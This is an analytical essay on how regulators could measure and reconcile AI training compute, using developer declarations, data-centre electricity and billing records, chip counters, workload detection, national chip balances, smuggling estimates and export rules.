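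Costs are no more reliable as a guide to compute. In early 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that its model Sonnet 3.7 didn't reach 10^26 FLOP and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a correction quoted by Willison (2025). At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million would buy about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s. At $4 and 30%, it would buy 8 × 10^24. Under these assumptions, the same budget could fall on either side of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so cost alone would be weak evidence for the Commission when it decides whether to designate a model.

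Anthropic's disclosure also weakens another of the study's suggestions. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, this test would flag an honest declaration from Anthropic as suspicious, and a less efficient developer could underreport its compute and still look normal.

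McCandlish warns that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which Erben and colleagues recommended for the EU, could miss some highly capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for regulating large developers, although it expects this to cover more of its own models.

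## What data centres can measure

A regulator that doesn't want to rely on a developer's own figures can use the data centre's records of its metered electricity, chips, customers' hours of use and network traffic. Converting any of these records into FLOP requires assumptions, some of which are much easier to check than others.

### From electricity to FLOP

Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 MW for 90 days. The other inputs below are also assumptions:

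Electricity used: 100 MW × 2,160 hours = 216 GWh

Electricity that reaches the computers, after cooling and other overhead: 216 / 1.2 = 180 GWh

Chip-hours, at 1.4 kW per chip: 180 GWh / 1.4 kW = 129 million

Operations, at 40% utilisation: 129 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.40 = 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

The last step applies the same hardware formula that developers use. The result would be 0.9 × 10^26 at 20% utilisation and 2.8 × 10^26 at 60%.

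The 1.4 kW covers the chip and its share of the surrounding processors, memory and network equipment. That is high for Nvidia's H100, whose peak speed is close to the 10^15 in the example. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open models, the H100 is rated at 700 W, and chips typically draw 60–80% of their rating. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) estimates the energy used by experiments on H100s at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, assuming 600 W per chip, 30% more for the surrounding equipment and a further 8% for the building. That comes to 0.84 kWh at the meter for each chip-hour, half of the 1.68 kWh in the example. At that rate, the same electricity would supply 256 million chip-hours.

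A figure of 1.4 kW would better suit a newer chip that draws more power, but newer chips are also faster. The example combines the power draw of one generation with the speed of another, so its total is probably too low.

The overhead factor of 1.2 is what operators call *power usage effectiveness*, the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites an industry average of 1.58 for 2023, while the Barcelona estimate uses 1.08. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

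| Change to the example | Chip-hours, millions | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 129 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Overhead factor of 1.58 | 98 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Barcelona figures for power and overhead | 256 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| Peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15, roughly that of Nvidia's B200 | 129 | 4.2 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 129 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 129 | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation of 60% | 129 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

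Even for H100s and 16-bit numbers alone, the total could vary eightfold, from 0.7 × 10^26 (an overhead of 1.58 and 20% utilisation) to 5.5 × 10^26 (the Barcelona figures and 60% utilisation). An inspector could narrow the range considerably by recording the chip model and metering the computing equipment separately, but the threefold uncertainty about utilisation would remain.

### What power shows about utilisation

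A chip draws more power when it does more arithmetic, so it might be possible to estimate its utilisation from its power reading. Enskat and Wiesner (2026) tested this in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, using almost 3,000 training runs on six kinds of chip. A straight line for each chip predicted its power from its utilisation with a typical error of about 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of examples the chip processes at once) reduced the error to about 1%.

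An auditor would have to infer utilisation from power, rather than power from utilisation, and that makes the error larger. On Nvidia's A100, each percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 W, and the single line was off by 11% on average. At 300 W, an 11% error is 33 W, or about 7 percentage points of utilisation, so a chip that seems to run at 40% could be running at 33% or 47%. The relationship did not hold at all with a batch size of one, where utilisation fell below 1.3% but the chips still drew about 60% as much power as with a batch of 128.

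The energy needed for each operation varies too. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on A100s. Operations on 8-bit whole numbers used the least, at 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and operations on 32-bit numbers used the most, at 19.5, about 25 times as much. Among 16-bit operations, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Most of this variation came from the numbers being multiplied, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. An auditor who knows the energy used and the number format exactly could still misestimate the number of operations by a factor of two.

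Kimpson and colleagues used these measurements to calculate how much undeclared work a power record can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared format. Two things limit it. The extra work has to fit within the uncertainty about energy, and it has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work is in 16-bit numbers and takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity, the limits are:

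energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

Here 0.51 is a low estimate of the picojoules per undeclared 8-bit operation, 0.26 allows for uncertainty about idle power, and the 2 accounts for the chip handling 8-bit numbers twice as fast. The smaller limit applies. The worst case is when *h* is 0.42 and both limits are 1.16. The power record then can't exclude undeclared work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity.

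That figure is deliberately pessimistic, because it sets every uncertain quantity to the value that helps a cheat most. The researchers constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41%. The limit falls to 5.9% under much stricter conditions, including a verifier who can rerun the declared work. So an electricity meter is a weak check on its own, but a fairly good one when the auditor can also inspect the work.

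### Counting the chips

Counting the installed chips gives an upper limit on a site's compute without a conversion from energy. A site with 60,000 chips can supply at most 130 million chip-hours in 90 days, or 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP at a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. Real training would fall far short of that, and the count doesn't show whether the chips were switched on. The limit still holds at any utilisation, provided the count is complete and the peak speed is right for the number format.

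The chip count is more useful when combined with the meter reading. In the example, 180 GWh spread over 60,000 chips is about 1.4 kW each. If an inspector found only 40,000 chips, each would have to account for 2.1 kW, three times the H100's rating. The site might also have many ordinary servers, or a hall that the inspector hasn't seen. As with the refinery whose coke seemed to contain more than 100% carbon, the mismatch is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show which figure is wrong.

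Even a simple count of operations needs an agreed peak speed for each chip. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Governing Through the Cloud* that 10^26 operations require about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. This implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. At a peak of 10^15, the same hardware would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Two offices using these two speeds would report totals that differ by about 60% for the same chips.

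### Cloud providers' records

A company that rents out chips has to know who used them and for how long, or it can't send a bill. Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' public policies and interviewed six of them about what they record:

| Record | Examples | Do providers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Groups of machines | Power, traffic between machines | Yes |
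| Single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do |
| The work itself | Code, data, settings | No, by design |

Chip-hours on a bill don't depend on assumptions about cooling or power. A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days is billed for 43 million chip-hours. The chips could perform at most 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, or between 0.3 and 0.9 × 10^26 at 20–60% utilisation. Because the customer pays for reserved chips even when they are idle, the bill shows how much computing was available, not how much was done.

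An invoice also has an advantage over a power station's emissions report because the two parties to it have opposing interests. The customer will object to paying for hours it didn't get, and the provider loses money if it records too few. This protection mostly disappears when the developer owns the data centre, as some of the largest do. Erben and colleagues also think cloud records are less valuable as a check when the developer and the provider are closely linked.

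Each provider's records cover only its own business. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the records as ready to use now, but notes that they omit privately owned hardware and don't add up one customer's use across several providers. The EU faces a further difficulty because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to a figure Erben and colleagues cite.

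Records of individual jobs would let an auditor divide a customer's hours between tasks. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers to declare what they intend to run, compare each declaration with the pattern of activity on the machines, and follow up when the two don't match. The provider would then act a little like an emissions verifier, and would have a similar conflict of interest because the customer pays it.

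### Counters on the chips

An Nvidia chip continuously reports its power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic, along with a figure called "GPU utilisation". This figure is the share of time in which the chip was doing anything, which is different from the utilisation in the hardware formula. In the experiments by Enskat and Wiesner, Nvidia chips reported 40–55% when they were achieving about 1% of their peak speed, and an AMD chip reported 100% at every batch size. Entering 100% in the formula when the true utilisation was 40% would give a total two and a half times the true figure.

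According to Ansari, the H100 already has other counters that record floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. In principle, these would replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one.

Reading detailed counters can greatly slow the work being monitored. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a monitoring method, based on one of Nvidia's debugging tools, that makes the work take between 13 and 54 times as long. Erben and colleagues note that when two programs run on one chip, current tools can't measure the utilisation of each. They would instead use the peak speed of the smallest number format in use, which may overstate the total but is unlikely to understate it.

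The bigger problem is that the operator's own software reads the counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that a dishonest operator could invent the values or replay old ones. Ansari concludes that tamper-resistant metering on the chip still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes measuring timing and memory behaviour instead, which needs no trusted counters. These measurements give evidence of whether a chip is busy, but they don't count FLOP.

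### Telling training from other work

A quarterly electricity total can't separate training from *inference*, which is running a finished model to serve users. Both mostly consist of multiplying large tables of numbers, often on the same chips, but their power use varies differently from moment to moment. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate, then pause to exchange results, and repeat this about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because users' requests arrive irregularly.

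In 2024, the best result Heim and colleagues could report was 95% accuracy at classifying AI work by model type, using chip data from a research cluster. They worried that a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. As late as April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Researchers have since published such rates from several experiments.

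Rahman and Tajdari took nine of the chip's standard readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second while the chip trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work. During training, the current showed a short, recognisable dip when the chip updated the model's parameters.

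Both teams used labelled examples to teach a program to recognise training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only the permitted work on an H200 and had a program flag anything that looked different. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the once-a-second rhythm in simulated readings from a single meter for a whole site.

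| Study | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.2% of cases correct; false alarms for 3% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% correct between training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second training windows flagged; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site, simulated | At least 96% of runs detected within five minutes, at a 1% false-alarm rate |

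These are good results, but even small error rates would produce many false alarms in a large data centre. Suppose 50 of 1,000 jobs are training runs. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari found, their program would catch about 49 of them and also flag 29 of the other jobs, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to about 6,800 an hour across 60,000 separately monitored chips. An inspector would have to combine the readings from chips that work on the same job, or monitor only a sample.

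The site-level method is the most practical of the four, since it needs only one meter outside the operator's control. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second would smooth out the rhythm. Real training speeds up and slows down, for example when a chip overheats. A simple test for a fixed frequency found 98% of the steady simulated runs but only 23% of those whose frequency varied, so Kimpson and colleagues use a method that follows the changes. However, they had to assume how much the power for serving users would fluctuate, so 96% isn't yet a measured accuracy. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also trigger the alarm.

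An operator that disguises its training can lower these detection rates, to 43% in the hardest case that Rahman and Tajdari tested. The method of recording permitted work is only as reliable as the recording. When Kimpson left idle periods out of it, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. That mistake is obvious, but if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program can learn to accept training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

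Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference would give the wrong total for a compute account, because the Commission's rule on what counts doesn't follow that line. The rule includes generating synthetic data, which looks like inference, and excludes failed experiments, which look exactly like training. The developer in the earlier example correctly declared 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A perfect classifier would leave out the developer's synthetic data and include its failed experiments and reward model, for a total of 1.45 × 10^25. The extra third isn't evidence of cheating, and better sensors wouldn't remove it.

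### Network traffic

A *network tap* copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. *Research Note*, a blog post by nacicankaya last updated in April 2026, examines whether taps could help to verify how a data centre uses its chips. Tapping the few fibres that connect the building to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Traffic between the chips is far heavier, so taps there would probably have to record random samples. They would cost roughly 0.2–1.5%. For a $5 billion data centre, that is less than $500,000 for the outside connections and $10–75 million for the inside ones.

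The tap could store each message's time, addressing information and *hash* (a short fingerprint calculated from the contents) instead of the message itself. If an inspector later asked about a message, the operator would have to produce the original, and a matching fingerprint would prove that it was genuine. The operator could keep its model secret until somebody had a reason to ask, but couldn't rewrite the record afterwards.

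Network traffic shows which chips worked together, but converting gigabytes of traffic into FLOP requires knowing a lot about the model. Suppose a developer declares a training run on 16,000 chips, but the taps show 24,000 chips exchanging data in a single pattern for the whole period. If all 24,000 were training the model at the same speed, the declared compute is a third too low. Electricity and billing records wouldn't reveal this if the developer had rented all 24,000 chips and said the other 8,000 were serving customers.

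Taps are further from practical use than meters or bills. Optical fibre is fairly easy to tap, but the copper cables inside a rack of machines are not, and chips in the same rack could exchange data without a tap recording it. nacicankaya recommends starting with a trial in a data centre that only runs finished models.

### Reports that operators already file

The EU already collects some of this information under its energy-efficiency rules. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their total energy use and the energy used by that equipment to a European database every year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the site's actual overhead factor, which would then not have to be assumed. The public sees only national and EU totals, and operators don't have to report how much of the energy went to training.

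The 500 kW reporting threshold is low enough for a compute account. A 500 kW site could run about 360 chips at 1.4 kW each, and they would take more than two years at 40% utilisation to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A site too small to report could therefore hardly train a model that meets the Act's threshold by itself. The greater risk to coverage is that large sites fail to report. To calculate a coverage rate, as inventory compilers do, officials would have to compare the reported energy with an independent estimate of data-centre electricity use, such as one from grid companies.

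The US Energy Information Administration surveys energy use in a sample of commercial buildings, which can produce an estimate for a type of building but not the figure for a particular site. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closer to a register of computing. It required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast links between its machines. That threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, so the 100 MW site in the example, with its 60,000 chips, would have been too small to report. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

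## How a country could total its computing

A national total added up from data centres' reports would leave out every site that doesn't report. A government could start from the supply of chips instead, much as inventory compilers start from the supply of fuel in the reference approach. The method suits AI chips fairly well. A few companies sell most of them, each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and most cross a border before anyone uses them, so they appear in company accounts and customs records.

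### The chip balance

Over a year, the stock of chips in a country changes like this:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

With invented figures:

1,000,000 + 100,000 + 700,000 − 50,000 − 50,000 = 1,700,000 chips

If the stock grew steadily, the country had 1,350,000 chips on average. Multiplying that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the chip-hours available:

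1,350,000 × 8,760 = 11.8 billion chip-hours

This is a ceiling on use. If the data centres' logs add up to 12.5 billion chip-hours, either the balance has missed some chips or the logs are wrong. If they add up to 9 billion, there may be no mistake, since some chips may be in warehouses or at sites too small to report. The ceiling is also too coarse to reveal a single training run. The 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier examples needs about 7 million chip-hours, or 0.06% of the total.

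The fuel check is stronger because fuel burns only once, so compilers expect supply and use to agree within a few per cent. A chip works for years and may sit idle, so the supply of chips gives only a maximum for the computing done. Errors in chip supply also last longer, because a shipment that customs officers overlook leaves the stock too low every year until those chips go out of use, while an overlooked shipment of coal affects only that year's total.

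Retirements are hard to observe, but for now they have little effect on the total. Epoch AI puts a chip's likely lifespan at three to six years, and its *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown that fast, chips more than three years old would make up only 6% of all the capacity ever sold. Delays between sale and use matter much more. At the same growth rate, total capacity sold was 20% lower three months ago than it is today. If chips start running three months after they are sold, an office that counts them at sale would therefore overstate the working stock by about a quarter.

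### Epoch AI's estimates

The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak speed with 8-bit numbers divided by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell. Epoch AI therefore takes Nvidia's revenue from AI computing, divides it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides again by estimated prices. For Google's own chips it works from Google's payments to its supplier Broadcom, and for Huawei's it relies on outside analysts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given totals for two generations of chips sold outside China through October 2025, which makes a check possible:

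| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

As with the German fuels, opposite errors partly cancel, so the total looks more accurate than its parts. Blackwell chips are also more than twice as fast, and if each counts as 2.3 H100s, the model's total is 7% below Nvidia's. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high. The Hopper comparison isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI took Huang's figure into account when it set its prices. Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwells counts the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so the number of chips is half that.

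A second database divides the chips among their owners. Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates of what each large company bought, then adjusts them to fit the companies' capital spending and Nvidia's statements about its biggest customers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in this database. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under Oracle but hadn't properly subtracted them from "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. An emissions inventory compiler would make the same mistake by forgetting to subtract the reporting sites' coal. The correction brought the ownership total into line with the sales total, but the ownership estimates start from the sales estimates, so this agreement only confirms the arithmetic.

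Epoch AI works out national shares from customs records and domestic production figures. It finds that since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, notes that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, the step that joins the processor to its memory. This makes the trade unusually easy to trace. The report also gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Having 18% of the chips but only 10% of the capacity implies that the average AI chip in China is about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

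Epoch AI had earlier put the American share at about 75%, as 何 also notes. That figure was for advanced AI capacity at the end of 2025, whereas the 72% covers everything acquired since 2022. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that other analysts give 50–75%. It adds that the United States publishes no single national figure because private companies own most of the equipment and measure it in different ways. The EU has exact numbers for some public machines, but private data centres hold far more chips. The register kept by its supercomputing body, EuroHPC, lists 1,528 chips in the Swedish computer Arrhenius, for example.

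Lists of individual clusters, such as the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), can't fill this gap. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's cluster data and warns that the figures for China are a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

### China's official figures

China publishes national totals for what it calls intelligent computing power, meaning capacity suited to AI, measured in EFLOPS (10^18 FLOP per second). It has two different totals for the end of June 2026. The industry ministry's figure is 2,185 EFLOPS, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave a figure about 10% higher, 2,400 EFLOPS, as Internet Info Agency (2026) reported.

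Each number is consistent with an earlier one, so neither looks like a misprint. The ministry's is 177% above the 788 EFLOPS reported for June 2025 in Gu's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (2025). The institute's is 50.9% above the 1,590 EFLOPS that China's National Data Administration published for the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The two bodies probably count different sites or rate the chips differently.

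Older figures are harder to reconcile. The same ministry put intelligent computing at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, out of 280 for computing of all kinds, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). If the ministry used the same definition for its later figure, intelligent computing grew almost ninefold in six months, to nearly three times the earlier total for all computing. No plausible number of new chips could explain that. The ministry may have switched from measuring 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit, at which an Nvidia A100 is 16 times as fast, or it may have widened its coverage. The 2024 figure is also hard to reconcile with a Chinese white paper translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper put the total for 2020 at 135 EFLOPS, with intelligent computing above 40%, or more than 54 EFLOPS. Intelligent computing would then have grown by less than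 two-thirds in the four years in which the AI boom began.

China also has something close to a coverage rate. According to CGTN (2026), the country had 1,880 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision at the end of March 2026, and a national platform that monitors computing and assigns work to it had connected 1,370 EFLOPS. That is 73% of the total, and the remaining 510 EFLOPS equals the peak speed of about 520,000 H100s. Officials can't necessarily see what a connected site trains.

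### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so some of China's supply arrives illegally. According to Epoch AI, indictments and news investigations point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes unnoticed, Epoch AI estimates that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000.

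Other estimates use different units. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. This could easily match the median of 660,000, since one Blackwell counts as more than two H100s. For 2024 alone, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.4 kW per chip, that would be about 1.1 million chips, but the conversion depends on the chip models and on whether the 1.5 GW includes cooling.

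The median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is only about 3% of world capacity, and smuggling doesn't change the world total because Nvidia recorded the sale, but the effect on China's total is large. Epoch AI puts documented smuggling, 300,000 H100-equivalents, at about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal supply of about 1.2 million. Adding the 660,000 gives 1.9 million, of which smuggled chips are about a third. The official figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 equals 1.6 million H100s, if it also refers to 16-bit numbers. The two counts are surprisingly close, but the uncertainty about smuggling alone would allow any total from 1.5 to 2.8 million, so their agreement is weak support for either.

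Customs records offer a better check, because two countries record the same shipment. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 H100s. Smuggling may explain the gap, because a smuggler has good reason to deceive Malaysian officials and much less reason to deceive Chinese ones. Such gaps can also have innocent causes. If a Malaysian server travels through Hong Kong, Malaysia may list it as an export to Hong Kong while China lists it as an import from Malaysia.

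### Stored chips and mixed types

Some chips are also sold legally but not used. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. A balance based on sales would include 5.3 billion chip-hours a year for these chips, though they are idle. Whoever compiles it would also have to decide which stock the chips belong to, since US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China but the chips have not reached the mainland.

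The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* sorts chips into deployed, installing and announced. Oracle said it had delivered 131,000 chips to a site in Abilene, Texas, in one quarter, and the index lists them as installing because delivery doesn't prove that they are running. The index also uses arithmetic to check reports. The Wall Street Journal had described a plan for 36,000 new chips at the Malaysian company Aolani. Aolani later said that another 22,000 would bring its total to just over 48,000, which implies that it has about 26,000 today, so the index removed the 36,000. The evidence is still uneven. The figure of 550,000 chips for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, one of the largest sites, comes from a post by Elon Musk.

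Adding up different chips requires a common unit, and the choice of unit affects the total. H100-equivalents compare chips by their 8-bit speed, though Epoch AI uses 16-bit speed for chips that can't handle 8-bit numbers. This unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, which often limit how quickly a finished model can serve users. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by a measure that includes them, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. FLOP is still the right unit for a limit on training compute, but officials should also publish the number of each chip model so that others can repeat the conversion.

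### Chips rented across a border

Suppose country A has 1,000,000 chips and companies from country B rent 150,000 of them. Country B has another 300,000 chips at home. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Country A | Country B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By territory | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 1,300,000 |
| By user | 850,000 | 450,000 | 1,300,000 |

Either rule works if both countries follow it. If A counts by territory and B by user, the sum is 1,450,000 because the rented chips appear in both accounts. If they do the reverse, the sum is 1,150,000 because the rented chips appear in neither.

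The choice makes a big difference for China. Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of the country's AI compute, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). One nominally Singaporean company, Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese companies such as Alibaba. A territorial count would leave those servers out of China's total. In August, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

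US export law now depends largely on who the user is. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that controls exports, confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In November BIS added a rule on remote access, which it says should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions (BIS, 2026).

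The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A centre that already does so must get a licence within 90 days. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, they would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations.

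The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres that share their work over a network, rather than to each customer. A developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators could apparently stay below it at every one, so adding up the licences won't give a count by user. The rule may help more with a count by territory. It also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American buyers there if the exporter reports the shipment. Those reports could supply the import figures for a chip balance.

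A compute account would do best to count each chip where it is located, because an inspector can go there, and to record the user's home country too. It isn't always clear who the user is. For example, cloud companies run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own customers. Epoch AI counts this computing under Anthropic, which pays for it, but not under OpenAI, which didn't pay for it before 2026. Including or excluding it may change the estimate for a developer by 10–25%.

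### Registers of chips and clusters

The United States has twice started to build accounts of this kind and then dropped them. The 2023 executive order would have listed large clusters, but its threshold was so high that a cluster just below it could have performed 10^25 operations in three days. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced worldwide licensing and gave many countries an allocation of computing power. According to BIS's *Advanced compute resources*, chips under an ordinary licence counted against the host country's allocation. If a company gained an approved status, its new chips counted against its own allocation or, with the highest status, against no country's. A country's allocation would therefore never have shown how many chips it had. The government announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and the November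 rule formally removed most of it.

Some rules already depend on chip counts. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), a licence to ship certain chips to China requires that shipments of the product there be no more than half of shipments to American users. Sellers therefore have to keep totals by destination, even if they never publish them. The final recipient of the chips must also check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. ChinaTalk argues that the US government needs customer checks of this kind to find out how China uses computing at all.

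A full register would go further and track each chip. For example, the plant that packages a chip could enter its serial number, and each later owner would report where the chip is, whether it is running and when it is taken out of use. It makes sense to start with the packaging plants because there are few of them and most are in Taiwan, though the register would miss chips made entirely in China. It would replace estimates based on revenue and prices with a count, but it would still depend on owners reporting locations truthfully.

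A chip's location could be checked remotely in some cases. Tavenner reports that US policymakers increasingly favour methods of doing this kind of verification. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. A chip that doesn't reply may be switched off, broken or in another country, and somebody would have to go and look to find out which.

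## Making the data-centre, developer and national counts add up

No government reconciles compute counts the way EU countries reconcile emissions counts, so the procedure below is an illustration. Its steps come from emissions practice and published proposals for verifying AI agreements. The figures for the example country are invented.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the basic idea *compute accounting*. An auditor compares the sources of computing with its uses and checks that the declared uses account for nearly all of the computing. They treat the search for undeclared data centres separately. A national account needs both, so it also compares the country's stock of chips with its data centres.

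The example country has 1,000,000 identical AI chips, and two large developers, A and B, do most of the computing. The whole reconciliation for one year looks like this:

| Step | Billion chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 1. National stock of chips × 8,760 hours | 8.76 |
| 2. Subtract the hours at reporting sites | −7.60 |
| 3. Subtract an estimate for smaller sites | −0.90 |
| **Unexplained difference between chips and sites** | **0.26** |
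| 4. Take the reporting sites' hours in use | 5.30 |
| 5. Subtract what developer A declares | −3.00 |
| Subtract what developer B declares | −1.90 |
| Subtract the hours of other customers | −0.30 |
| 6. Subtract the hours of a run that crossed the year-end | −0.10 |
| **Unexplained difference between sites and users** | **0.00** |

Step 7 is to convert the hours of individual training runs to FLOP.

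### Why the account uses chip-hours

Utilisation is the least reliable figure in the calculation. Baker and colleagues write that it can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, and that there is no simple way to measure it. Chip-hours are much easier to establish, because cloud companies already bill by them and a meter on each server's power supply can record when the server was running.

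Converting chip-hours to FLOP before reconciling the counts would create false gaps. Suppose developer A measures its utilisation at 36%, while the data centres assume 40%. A's 3.00 billion chip-hours would then be 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP in its declaration and 4.3 × 10^27 in the data centres' records. The difference of more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP would look like a large undeclared training run, even though both report the same chip-hours.

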